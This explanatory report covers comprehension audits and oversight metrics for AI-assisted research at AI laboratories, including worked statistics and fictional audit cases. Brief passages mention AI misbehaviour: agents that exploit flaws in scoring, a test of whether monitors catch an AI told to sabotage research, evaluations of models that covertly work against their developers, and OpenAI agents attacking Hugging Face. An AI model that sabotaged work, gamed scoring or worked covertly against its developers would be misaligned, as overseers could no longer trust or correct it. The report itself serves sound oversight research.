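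The auditors need as much technical knowledge as the laboratory's experts, and they work inside the laboratory for months. They follow its experiments and planned releases, along with proxy measures such as review comments. They can hold only a limited number of audits, so they mostly choose work that seems important, novel or poorly reviewed, but they should also choose some at random. If their preparation suggests that the risk is low or that people engaged closely with the work, they can write a short screening report instead of holding a meeting. Work chosen at random must still have a meeting, because skipping the teams that look good would distort the results.

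The team doesn't know about the audit while the auditors prepare. Once the auditors are ready, the laboratory proposes who will attend, and the auditors check the names against the project's history and can insist on others. The meeting has to happen before the team has time to learn what it should already have known. Bodkin and colleagues don't specify the deadline, although three days' notice would be a very different test from three weeks'. If the laboratory misses the deadline, it can't release anything that depends on the work until the meeting happens.

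A meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. Contributors may use AI to find and display a graph or a piece of code, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it. The auditors paraphrase answers to check that they have understood them, then ask follow-up questions. They should make allowances for nerves, disabilities and limited fluency in the language.

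### What the auditors grade

The auditors grade understanding in five areas and expect more depth in some than in others. The questions below show how the areas might apply to the sycophancy experiment.

| Area | Possible question | Depth required |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Why add a training step instead of changing the data? | Deep understanding |
| Software implementation | What does the code do if a training run crashes? | Deep understanding |
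| Process | Which versions of the step did the agents abandon, and why? | Deep understanding |
| Key findings | How did you obtain the figures of 30% and 10%? | Familiarity |
| Analysis of results | Did anything odd turn up in the results, and what did you do about it? | Familiarity |

A third depth, limited understanding, applies to the inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour. Contributors needn't know more about these than the rest of the industry does. This is Bodkin and colleagues' answer to the objection that nobody fully understands neural networks, and it seems right, because an audit that everyone fails would measure nothing.

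But these depths suit engineering better than alignment research, where the hardest question is often what a result means. The reviewer who never noticed the shorter answers might describe the design, code and process in detail and be quite familiar with the headline figures. An auditor could fail that reviewer for missing an anomaly in the results, or could decide that the shorter answers were a root cause that nobody was required to know. For alignment work, a laboratory should probably also require deep understanding of the findings and their analysis, and have auditors ask people to predict new results.

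The standard requires that, for every important aspect, at least one person on the team can answer. This is realistic for collaborative research, but it gives large teams an advantage. If each person can answer 60% of the questions and their gaps are unrelated, a team of four can answer about 97% between them. A pass shows that somebody on the team has the knowledge, but that person may leave. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that for important systems, the remaining staff should have about two months to learn what a departed expert knew.

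The audit has three grades. A *pass* requires minimally acceptable understanding in every area. A *conditional pass* covers gaps in less important parts, or gaps left by staff who have left, and sets a deadline for closing them. A *failure* can result from a single critical gap, and it stops development of the contribution, and any release that depends on it, until the team shows that it understands the work. Teams can appeal, but after repeated failures a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

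### Two fictional audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which they generated with Anthropic's model Claude Fable and then edited. In one, a five-person team has built an experiment harness, a program that fine-tunes a model in many different ways, scores each resulting model and automatically sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. The automatic tests pass and people have reviewed every pull request, but the auditors choose the harness because the team's output has tripled while review comments per line have fallen.

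The team lead explains the design well. The score combines accuracy, performance on tests of existing abilities, and a safety-filter score. A single ranking lets the harness promote models automatically, whereas separate pass marks had held up too many experiments. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead says the harness would exclude it. The auditor asks to see where in the code, and a colleague finds that the harness instead fills in each missing score with the median of the completed runs. The auditor asks whether an unfinished run has ever beaten finished ones, and nobody knows.

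Some made-up scores, weighted equally, show how that could happen:

| Run | Accuracy | Existing abilities | Safety filter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80.0 |
| B | 74 | 84 | 70 | 76.0 |
| C | 78 | 76 | 80 | 78.0 |
| D, stopped early | 85 | 80 (filled in) | 80 (filled in) | 81.7 |

The harness would promote model D, which never went through the safety filter.

The team passes on architecture and design but fails on implementation, so the contribution fails. The harness may not promote any more models until the team has corrected the scoring, shown that it understands the code, and found out whether an unfinished run was ever promoted. A fixed questionnaire could easily have missed the problem, because excluding unfinished runs is sensible and a grader who hadn't read the code would probably have accepted the lead's answer.

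In the other case, a three-person team has written an evaluation report on a model that is nearly ready for release. The logs show the auditors that the team ran one set of benchmarks twice, and that results on a reasoning benchmark swung by six points in the first run. The engineer suggests three possible causes: a bug in the data loading order, competition for a shared computing cluster, or ordinary variation between runs. A second run, with a new random seed and a reserved machine, gave normal results, so the engineer reported those. Finding the cause would have taken two days, and the report was due that week. The engineer can't justify excluding the first run and, after searching the bug tracker, admits that nobody recorded the problem there.

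This analysis is flawed, because a normal second run doesn't show that the first result was wrong. The team still passes, with recommendations for improvement. The engineer knows what happened, what might explain it and what remains unresolved, and can follow the auditor's criticism. Bodkin and colleagues treat the flaw as an error of scientific judgement rather than a failure of comprehension. They hope people will be more honest about mistakes if admitting one doesn't fail the audit.

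Separating understanding from correctness makes the audit a cleaner measure of understanding, but a pass doesn't show that the research is sound. The distinction is also blurry, since a stricter auditor might say that anyone who can't justify dropping an inconvenient result doesn't understand the analysis. Bodkin and colleagues constructed both cases to illustrate the grading, so the cases are not evidence that real auditors would find real gaps or agree on how to grade them.

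### How many audits a laboratory needs

The earlier formula for random readings, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to audits, with p as the share of contributions that would fail. Setting it equal to a chosen chance c of finding a failure and solving for n gives the number of audits a laboratory needs:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 10% and c = 90%, this gives 21.9, so a laboratory needs 22 audits. Rounding up in the same way gives Bodkin and colleagues' table:

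| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The proposal mainly addresses the risk that a laboratory could lose understanding across much of its research, which 17 audits a quarter would very likely reveal. If only 1% of contributions would fail an audit, however, it would take 230 audits to have a 90% chance of finding one.

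A laboratory that passes all its audits will want to know what it can claim. After n passes and no failures, the highest failure rate that it can't rule out with 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the laboratory passes all 22 audits, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 13%, so one contribution in eight could still fail. The laboratory would need 59 straight passes to bring the limit below 5%.

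These figures hold only for a random sample of the whole laboratory. Auditors who know only part of the laboratory might take all 22 contributions from three teams. If one team in ten had stopped understanding its work, those three teams would have only a 27% chance of including such a team.

Grading mistakes also matter, because a failure in one important area can fail the whole contribution. If every team understood its work perfectly but auditors wrongly failed 2% of teams in each of the five areas, almost 10% of audits would end in an undeserved failure, assuming the mistakes are independent. Across 22 audits, the chance of at least one such failure would be 89%. The chance of seeing a failure would be about the same if auditors made no mistakes and 10% of contributions deserved to fail. So one failure justifies a closer look, which is how Bodkin and colleagues intend to use it, but it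 doesn't show that a laboratory has a problem.

### The pilot and its 90% target

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, in which failures would not stop any work. Two external auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the laboratory works and then conduct two audits a week together. Both would work full-time for three months, or roughly 1,000 hours between them. The laboratory's staff would spend only about 150 hours, mostly in four-person meetings, excluding the time needed to give the auditors access and training.

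The main constraint is the supply of auditors. A laboratory that wanted 22 audits a quarter in each of ten departments would need about 20 full-time auditors, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations have the necessary expertise.

The 90% agreement target applies to the two auditors' ratings of each area before they discuss it. But auditors could reach this target by chance. If each independently passes 95% of areas, they will both pass 90.25% (0.95²) and both fail 0.25% (0.05²), so they will agree on 90.5%.

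The pilot therefore needs a statistic that corrects for chance, which Bodkin and colleagues don't mention. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. The table compares two imaginary pairs of auditors. Each auditor grades 100 areas and passes 95 of them.

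| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both auditors pass the area | 90 | 93 |
| Only one passes it | 10 | 4 |
| Neither passes it | 0 | 3 |
| Agreement | 90% | 96% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.58 |

Pair A meets the target even though its two auditors found no problems in common. When problems are this rare, one changed judgment can also shift kappa considerably. If one auditor in Pair B had passed one of the three areas that both had marked down, kappa would have dropped from 0.58 to about 0.42. A pilot should also report the raw counts, so that readers can see how many problems both auditors found.

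Even a high kappa would show only that two auditors who heard the same answers graded them alike, not whether another pair asking other questions would have reached the same grade. Repeating the examination with new auditors is difficult because the team will have learned from the first meeting.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation. If the pilot finds hardly any gaps, its results wouldn't show whether the staff understand their work well or the audit is bad at finding gaps. One remedy would be to also examine stand-ins, who would be capable researchers from another team who have read only a summary of the work. If they passed as often as the people who directed it, the audit would clearly be too easy. Including them should also add failing grades, which would make kappa more stable. Ideally, the auditors wouldn't know who the stand-ins were, so the laboratory would have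 to remove names from the project's records.

### Where to set the pass mark

A pass requires "minimal acceptable understanding", so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that there is a minimum level of understanding below which people can still approve an AI system's work but can no longer oversee it. They call this level the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It consists of three abilities:

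- *Verification:* challenging an output and finding unsupported steps or contradictions, even when it reads well.
- *Reconstruction:* rebuilding the reasoning without AI, under time pressure.
- *Boundary awareness:* recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping or calling for help.

Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, so an average score would be misleading. They also want people to take the checks without AI help. A programmer might diagnose planted bugs or trace the cause of an incident, and a doctor might review a patient's chart with planted errors. Lin and colleagues don't require people to be able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer can forget a language's syntax, for example, but must still be able to reason about how the program could fail.

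The comprehension audit tests reconstruction most directly, by having researchers explain the work. It covers boundary awareness less, but auditors could easily add a question such as "What result would have made you stop this release?"

Lin and colleagues give no number for the threshold. In response to the criticism that it is too abstract, they say that each field has to specify its own version. That is reasonable for a general framework, but it leaves the hardest part to the laboratories. They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, because AI help hides the loss until something goes wrong. The mechanism is plausible, but they support it with argument and earlier research on automation rather than an experiment of their own.

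A laboratory could test this claim by giving staff a comprehension test and then a simulated emergency, such as a training run that a hidden fault has corrupted, to diagnose without AI. The results might follow either of these invented patterns:

| Score on the comprehension test | Share who find the fault, if oversight collapses suddenly | Share who find it, if oversight declines gradually |
|---|---|---|
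| 40 | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 12% | 45% |
| 60 | 80% | 60% |
| 70 | 85% | 75% |

If oversight collapses suddenly, the pass mark should be between 50 and 60. If it declines gradually, there is no natural pass mark, and the laboratory has to decide how much risk to accept. It might require 70 from the people responsible for a system that monitors agents, and 50 from those who built a graphing tool.

Other professions offer limited guidance. Regulators already examine nuclear reactor operators, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that those examinations cover engineered systems with well-understood principles. AI auditors will more often face questions that nobody can fully answer.

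Individuals can also set a pass mark for themselves. In *understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) describes adding a five-question quiz to explanations of code changes. He won't share code until he can pass the quiz, and he follows the same rule when reviewing other people's code. He compares the quiz to a speed regulator because it stops the AI from getting ahead of his understanding. The quiz takes far less effort than an audit and applies to every change instead of a small sample. But a programmer can relax the rule under a deadline, and nobody else learns whether they passed.

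### Objections to the audits

Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and the ban on AI answers to keep people from cramming for an audit. They also say a failure must not affect anyone's performance review, so that staff have less reason to cheat. Staff would still have some reason, because a failure can delay their colleagues' release.

Researchers who cram for the examination do come to understand the work, but they study only the contributions the auditors have chosen, so the sample no longer represents the rest. If 20% of contributions would fail an unannounced examination, and advance notice lets half of the teams responsible fill their gaps in time, the auditors will see a failure rate of 10%, while the rate among unexamined contributions will still be 20%.

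Audits might also be superficial. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues propose using expert auditors with deep access and enough time to prepare, but the volume of AI output is a problem for auditors too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the outside investigation of OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The three researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A comprehension audit is much narrower, and about 45 hours of auditors' time for each contribution may be enough. But an auditor who relied on an AI summary of the experiment harness might have believed, as the team lead did, that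 the harness excluded unfinished runs.

Even good auditors may hesitate to report a failure if they depend on the laboratory for money or access. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is a legal requirement for external audits by auditors the laboratory doesn't choose, with a separate board to review their work. Current arrangements fall far short of that. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. A firm with that much invested in a partnership could find it awkward to stop its partner's release.

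Competition could also lead laboratories to weaken the audits, for instance by lowering the pass mark or choosing easier contributions. Bodkin and colleagues reply that publishing the results would make this harder, and that laboratories have their own reasons to keep control of their research. They concede that rules binding all competitors would be the strongest protection. This seems right, because without such rules a laboratory that pauses after a failure is delayed while its competitors continue.

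Bodkin and colleagues argue that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, in response to people who think AI could replace human reviewers. Lin and colleagues add that better AI may make human oversight more fragile, because people get less practice when failures are rare.

### Has any laboratory tried it?

No laboratory appears to have announced a pilot by December 2026, but the access a pilot would need is starting to exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Bodkin and colleagues say the second level would be enough for comprehension audits, because it gives auditors deep access for months and lets them interview staff.

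Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that the company has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The aim is to reduce the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. A comprehension audit instead addresses the possibility that the company's own staff do not understand those systems either.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The evaluators can talk to the researchers responsible for the work, but none of these assignments includes testing what those researchers understand.

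The terms might also make such a test difficult. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Comprehension auditors must be able to call in anyone who played a material part in the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

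The expert time needed for a pilot is in proportion to what laboratories already accommodate. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full-time, that is about 4,000 hours, roughly four times what the 22 comprehension audits would take.

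## A company-wide set of oversight measures and how to combine them

An audit shows whether one team understands one piece of work. A company also needs to know whether its oversight as a whole is keeping up with its agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight.

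Oversight can be divided into understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. A manager who can stop a release but doesn't understand the experiment it depends on has only part of what oversight requires, as does someone who understands the experiment but can't stop the release.

Chan and colleagues then distinguish three quantities. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs, *oversight achieved* is how much it gets, and *oversight capacity* is how much the company could provide with its expertise, staff and tools. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved. Suppose a week's results need 500 hours of review, and the staff could provide 200 but provide only 120. The gap is 380 hours, and the company could close 80 hours of it without hiring anyone.

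Hours are only an example of a unit, since an hour of review by someone who doesn't understand the method achieves little. Chan and colleagues don't propose a unit. They focus on changes in the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much delay and expense oversight is worth.

Automation could move the gap in either direction:

| What changes | How the gap could narrow | How it could widen |
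|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Agents do routine work, so people have more time for review | The company employs fewer researchers, or they use the time to run more experiments |
| Understanding | Agents leave detailed logs that people can inspect | People lose hands-on knowledge of the code, or results rely on unfamiliar mathematics |
| Supervision | AI tools monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept | People give agents instructions and don't check what they do |
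| Errors | More capable systems make fewer mistakes | Systems make more mistakes, or exploit flaws in how people score them |
| Decisions | | Agents produce more work to review, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision |

Chan and colleagues make the optimistic case by comparing AI to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. But this works because compilers, the programs that translate the code, rarely make mistakes. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so people still have to work out which tasks the agents got right.

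The volume of work is also growing quickly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), each OpenAI researcher was running 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. That is about 40 a week, so a researcher who spent a 40-hour week only reading would have one hour for each agent-workday. The August figures implied about 2.6 hours, although the two reports may count working time slightly differently.

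### Where researchers' time goes

Most of the 14 measures concern automation more than comprehension. They include staff surveys, headcount, lists of what agents may do without approval, and a controlled test of whether detection systems would catch an AI told to sabotage research. The measures that come closest to showing whether people understand the work are how researchers spend their time and defect rates measured in retrospect.

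The company would measure time allocation with software that classifies what each researcher has on screen. The categories would include writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each.

The mean and the median are both useful. If 5 of 20 researchers spend all their time on review and the other 15 spend none, the mean is 25% but the median is zero, and only those five people have any understanding that comes from review.

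The company should also divide total review time by the number of outputs. Twenty researchers who work 40 hours a week and spend 25% of their time on review provide 200 hours, or 12 minutes for each of 1,000 outputs. If they later spend 40% of their time on review but their agents produce 4,000 outputs, each output gets 4.8 minutes, which is 60% less than before even though the researchers spend more of their time on review.

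Chan and colleagues rate the measure's feasibility as moderate, because a company would have to build the software and address its employees' privacy concerns. They rate its sensitivity as low to moderate, since a detailed breakdown could reveal strategic priorities. They also list several limits:

- Time spent on a task says little about the quality of the work.
- It is hard to combine figures for people with different skills and problems.
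- Software can't see mental effort, or thinking that people do away from the screen.
- Time allocation can change because the company's priorities have changed.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once during peak use. Software could record that a researcher spent an hour on review, but it could not easily record how much attention each agent's work received.

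A low figure is therefore more informative than a high one. If reading an output in depth takes four hours and the average output gets five minutes, people can't have read most outputs in depth. But if the average is four hours, they may still have understood very little.

Companies would also need common categories. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed list of the tasks that make up AI research. In September, OpenAI used an Epoch taxonomy to sort its agents' output into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Classifying people's time the same way could show, for instance, that agents produce most of the analysis while hardly anyone spends time on it.

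### Which defects people find, and when

For a retrospective, a company takes random samples of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each output, it records what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped, and what defects people found. For each defect, it records the severity and whether people found it during review, afterwards, or once the work was in use. The company then reports the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery, separately for each level of severity. It can also group the outputs by level of review to see how many defects get past each kind of check.

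Chan and colleagues consider this the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies, and they rate its feasibility as low to moderate. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but experts may disagree about a scientific paper, and its defects may emerge only long after publication. Many outputs also combine human and AI work. The figures are moderately to highly sensitive because they could expose poor oversight. Companies may define "defect" and "review" differently, and existing checks may catch human errors more readily than AI ones.

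Defect rates also lag, because a defect doesn't count until somebody finds it. Suppose people find 10% of the remaining flaws each month. By the end of December they will have found 69% of the flaws in work from the end of January, but only 19% of those in work from the end of October. The January work will look 3.6 times as flawed even if both were equally good. A company should therefore compare outputs of the same age, for example by counting defects found within 90 days.

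A falling defect rate can also mean that people are missing more defects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and reviewers check 200 at random, notice 45% of the flaws in them, and record nine defects. A year later 200 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, but reviewers check only 50. If they still notice 45% of the flaws, they record four or five. The number of defects recorded per 1,000 outputs has halved, although the true rate has doubled. The average time to discovery can also mislead, because it leaves out flaws that nobody finds. If people stop finding the difficult ones, the average may improve.

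A falling intervention rate is also ambiguous unless a second measure helps to explain it. Anthropic reports that human interventions per session in its internal use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that the agents really had improved.

Chan and colleagues say that a rising defect rate could indicate greater oversight demand if the level of oversight stays constant. A company could keep it constant by having people outside the team recheck the same number of randomly chosen outputs each quarter, with the same thoroughness, whatever review the outputs had already received. These rechecks would also make comparisons between levels of review fairer, because closely reviewed work would no longer show more defects just because people had looked harder. It could still show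 more because companies choose risky work for close review. A company could remove that bias by assigning some outputs to closer review at random.

### What companies have reported

As of December 2026, no company appears to have published review time or defect rates by level of review. OpenAI's closest figure to review time is the number of documented workweeks in each research area. Workweeks in safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, because OpenAI hired more people and existing researchers moved into the field. These figures show what people work on, but not how much of their time they spend reviewing agents' output.

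According to Mint, Anthropic's published figures show that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development in one week in July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standard methods for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

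The public evidence on defects is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Some OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. Neither account gives the share of these mistakes that get past reviewers.

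In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam credits OpenAI and Google with new data on how they use AI internally, and says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. But he is interested in how long a task agents can complete, not in how well people understand the results.

Outsiders would also struggle to check the figures. Chan and colleagues note that companies would collect most of them internally and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations could collect the data using standard protocols, and that companies could share the most sensitive figures only with auditors or governments. When Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment in November, METR could still disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing evidence. A similar rule would stop a company from leaving out its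 worst results without disclosing it.

Bodkin and colleagues object that the measures set no threshold for action, and note that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what value of its published metrics would trigger limits. This is a fair criticism of the figures published so far, but a company could add a threshold. For example, it might decide in advance to halt any release that depends on a research area if random rechecks find serious flaws in more than 5% of that area's results. The choice of 5% would be a matter of judgement, but so is the pass mark for a comprehension audit.

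### Combining reading with detection

Reading and planted-error tests are more informative together. Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs a week, 100 of them flawed. People read 5% at random and, as planted-error tests suggest, catch 45% of the flaws in what they read. Then

flawed outputs caught = 100 × 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25.

Of every 100 flawed outputs, people catch about 2. The other 98 pass, 95 because nobody read them and about 3 because a reader missed the flaw.

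To improve this, the laboratory could read twice as many outputs, raise its readers' detection rate to 90%, or choose its 50 readings from a group of 100 risky outputs that contains 40 of the flawed ones.

| Change | Flawed outputs read | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.25 | 97.75 |
| Read 100 outputs instead of 50 | 10 | 4.5 | 95.5 |
| Catch 90% of flaws instead of 45% | 5 | 4.5 | 95.5 |
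| Choose the 50 from the risky group | 20 | 9 | 91 |
| All three | 40 | 36 | 64 |

Doubling the amount of reading and doubling the detection rate have the same effect. Even perfect readers would catch only five flawed outputs if they read 5% at random. Better selection helps most here, and it requires no extra reading time if the laboratory knows where the risks are. With all three changes, 64 flawed outputs still pass, 60 of them outside the risky group.

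These calculations assume that the chance of noticing a flaw doesn't depend on which outputs people read or how many. In practice it may depend on both. If readers cover twice as many outputs in the same hours, they have half as long for each. If their detection rate also halves, they would catch 2.25 flawed outputs, the same as before. Risky work may also be harder to check. If readers noticed only 20% of the flaws in the risky group, their 50 readings would catch 4 flawed outputs instead of 9. The laboratory should therefore measure detection rates on the same kind of work, and with the same time for each output, as in its actual reviews.

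It can also estimate how much of its work is flawed, using the same correction as in error seeding. In 13 weeks at the original rate, people would read 650 outputs and find flaws in about 29, which gives a corrected estimate of 10%. The limited number of readings alone leaves a range of about 7% to 14%. Measuring the detection rate on only 20 planted errors alone leaves a range of about 7% to 17%, so planting more errors may improve the estimate more than reading more outputs would.

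### Why a single score would mislead

A company might be tempted to average its measures into one oversight score. Three imaginary laboratories, each with 100 flawed outputs, show the problem.

| Laboratory | Outputs read | Flaws noticed in what people read | Average score | Flawed outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% | 9 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25 |

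All three laboratories have the same score, but laboratory C catches nearly three times as many flawed outputs as the others. Laboratory B needs more readers, but hiring them would hardly help laboratory A, whose high reading share hides its poor detection.

Multiplying the two percentages solves this problem, because people can notice flaws only in outputs they read. But multiplying in a third score, for extending the work, would make no sense. Suppose laboratory C's reviewers recognise common mistakes, such as training on the test data, but can't predict the result of any new experiment. Multiplying by 0% would give the laboratory a score of zero, although its reviewers still catch 25 flawed outputs. Averaging 50%, 50% and 0% would give 33%, the same as a laboratory that scores 33% on all three measures, even though laboratory C's reviewers can't tell the company whether a safety method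 will work on its next model.

Averaging across different kinds of research can be just as misleading. If a company reads half of its 900 routine outputs and 5 of its 100 safety-critical ones, it reads 45.5% of its work overall but only 5% of its safety-critical work.

### A table for each research area

A company should instead report the measures side by side, with a separate table for each research area and level of importance. The table below uses invented figures for three months of high-importance work on training models to be safe.

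| Measure | Result | Denominator | 95% interval | Result for human research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in depth | 30% | 120 accepted results | Full count | 60% |
| Planted errors caught without AI | 45% | 40 flawed papers | 31–60% | 55% |
| False alarms without AI | 15% | 40 sound papers | 7–29% | 12% |
| Reproduced within 48 hours | 40% | 20 attempts | 22–61% | 70% |
| Average score on the unaided test | 50 of 100 | 30 people | 43–57 | 65 |
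| Serious defects found by random recheck | 10% | 50 accepted results | 4–21% | 6% |
| Comprehension audits passed | 83% | 6 audits | 44–97% | None |

The denominators matter because 83% sounds more reassuring than five audits out of six. The intervals show only the uncertainty from small samples, so the company should also publish its methods. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The reasons included the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

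The human baselines need intervals too. In this example, people are clearly reading less of the AI-produced work and scoring lower on the unaided test. The difference in planted errors caught could easily be due to chance. If the human baseline for reproduction also comes from 20 attempts, its interval runs from 48% to 85% and overlaps with the interval for AI-produced work, even though the difference looks large.

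Filling in every row for every area would take a lot of time. With six research areas and two levels of importance, the planted-error tests alone would need 960 papers a quarter, or 4,800 hours at five hours per paper. A laboratory could instead complete the full table each quarter for only the two or three areas that its next release depends on, and pool a year's results for the rest.
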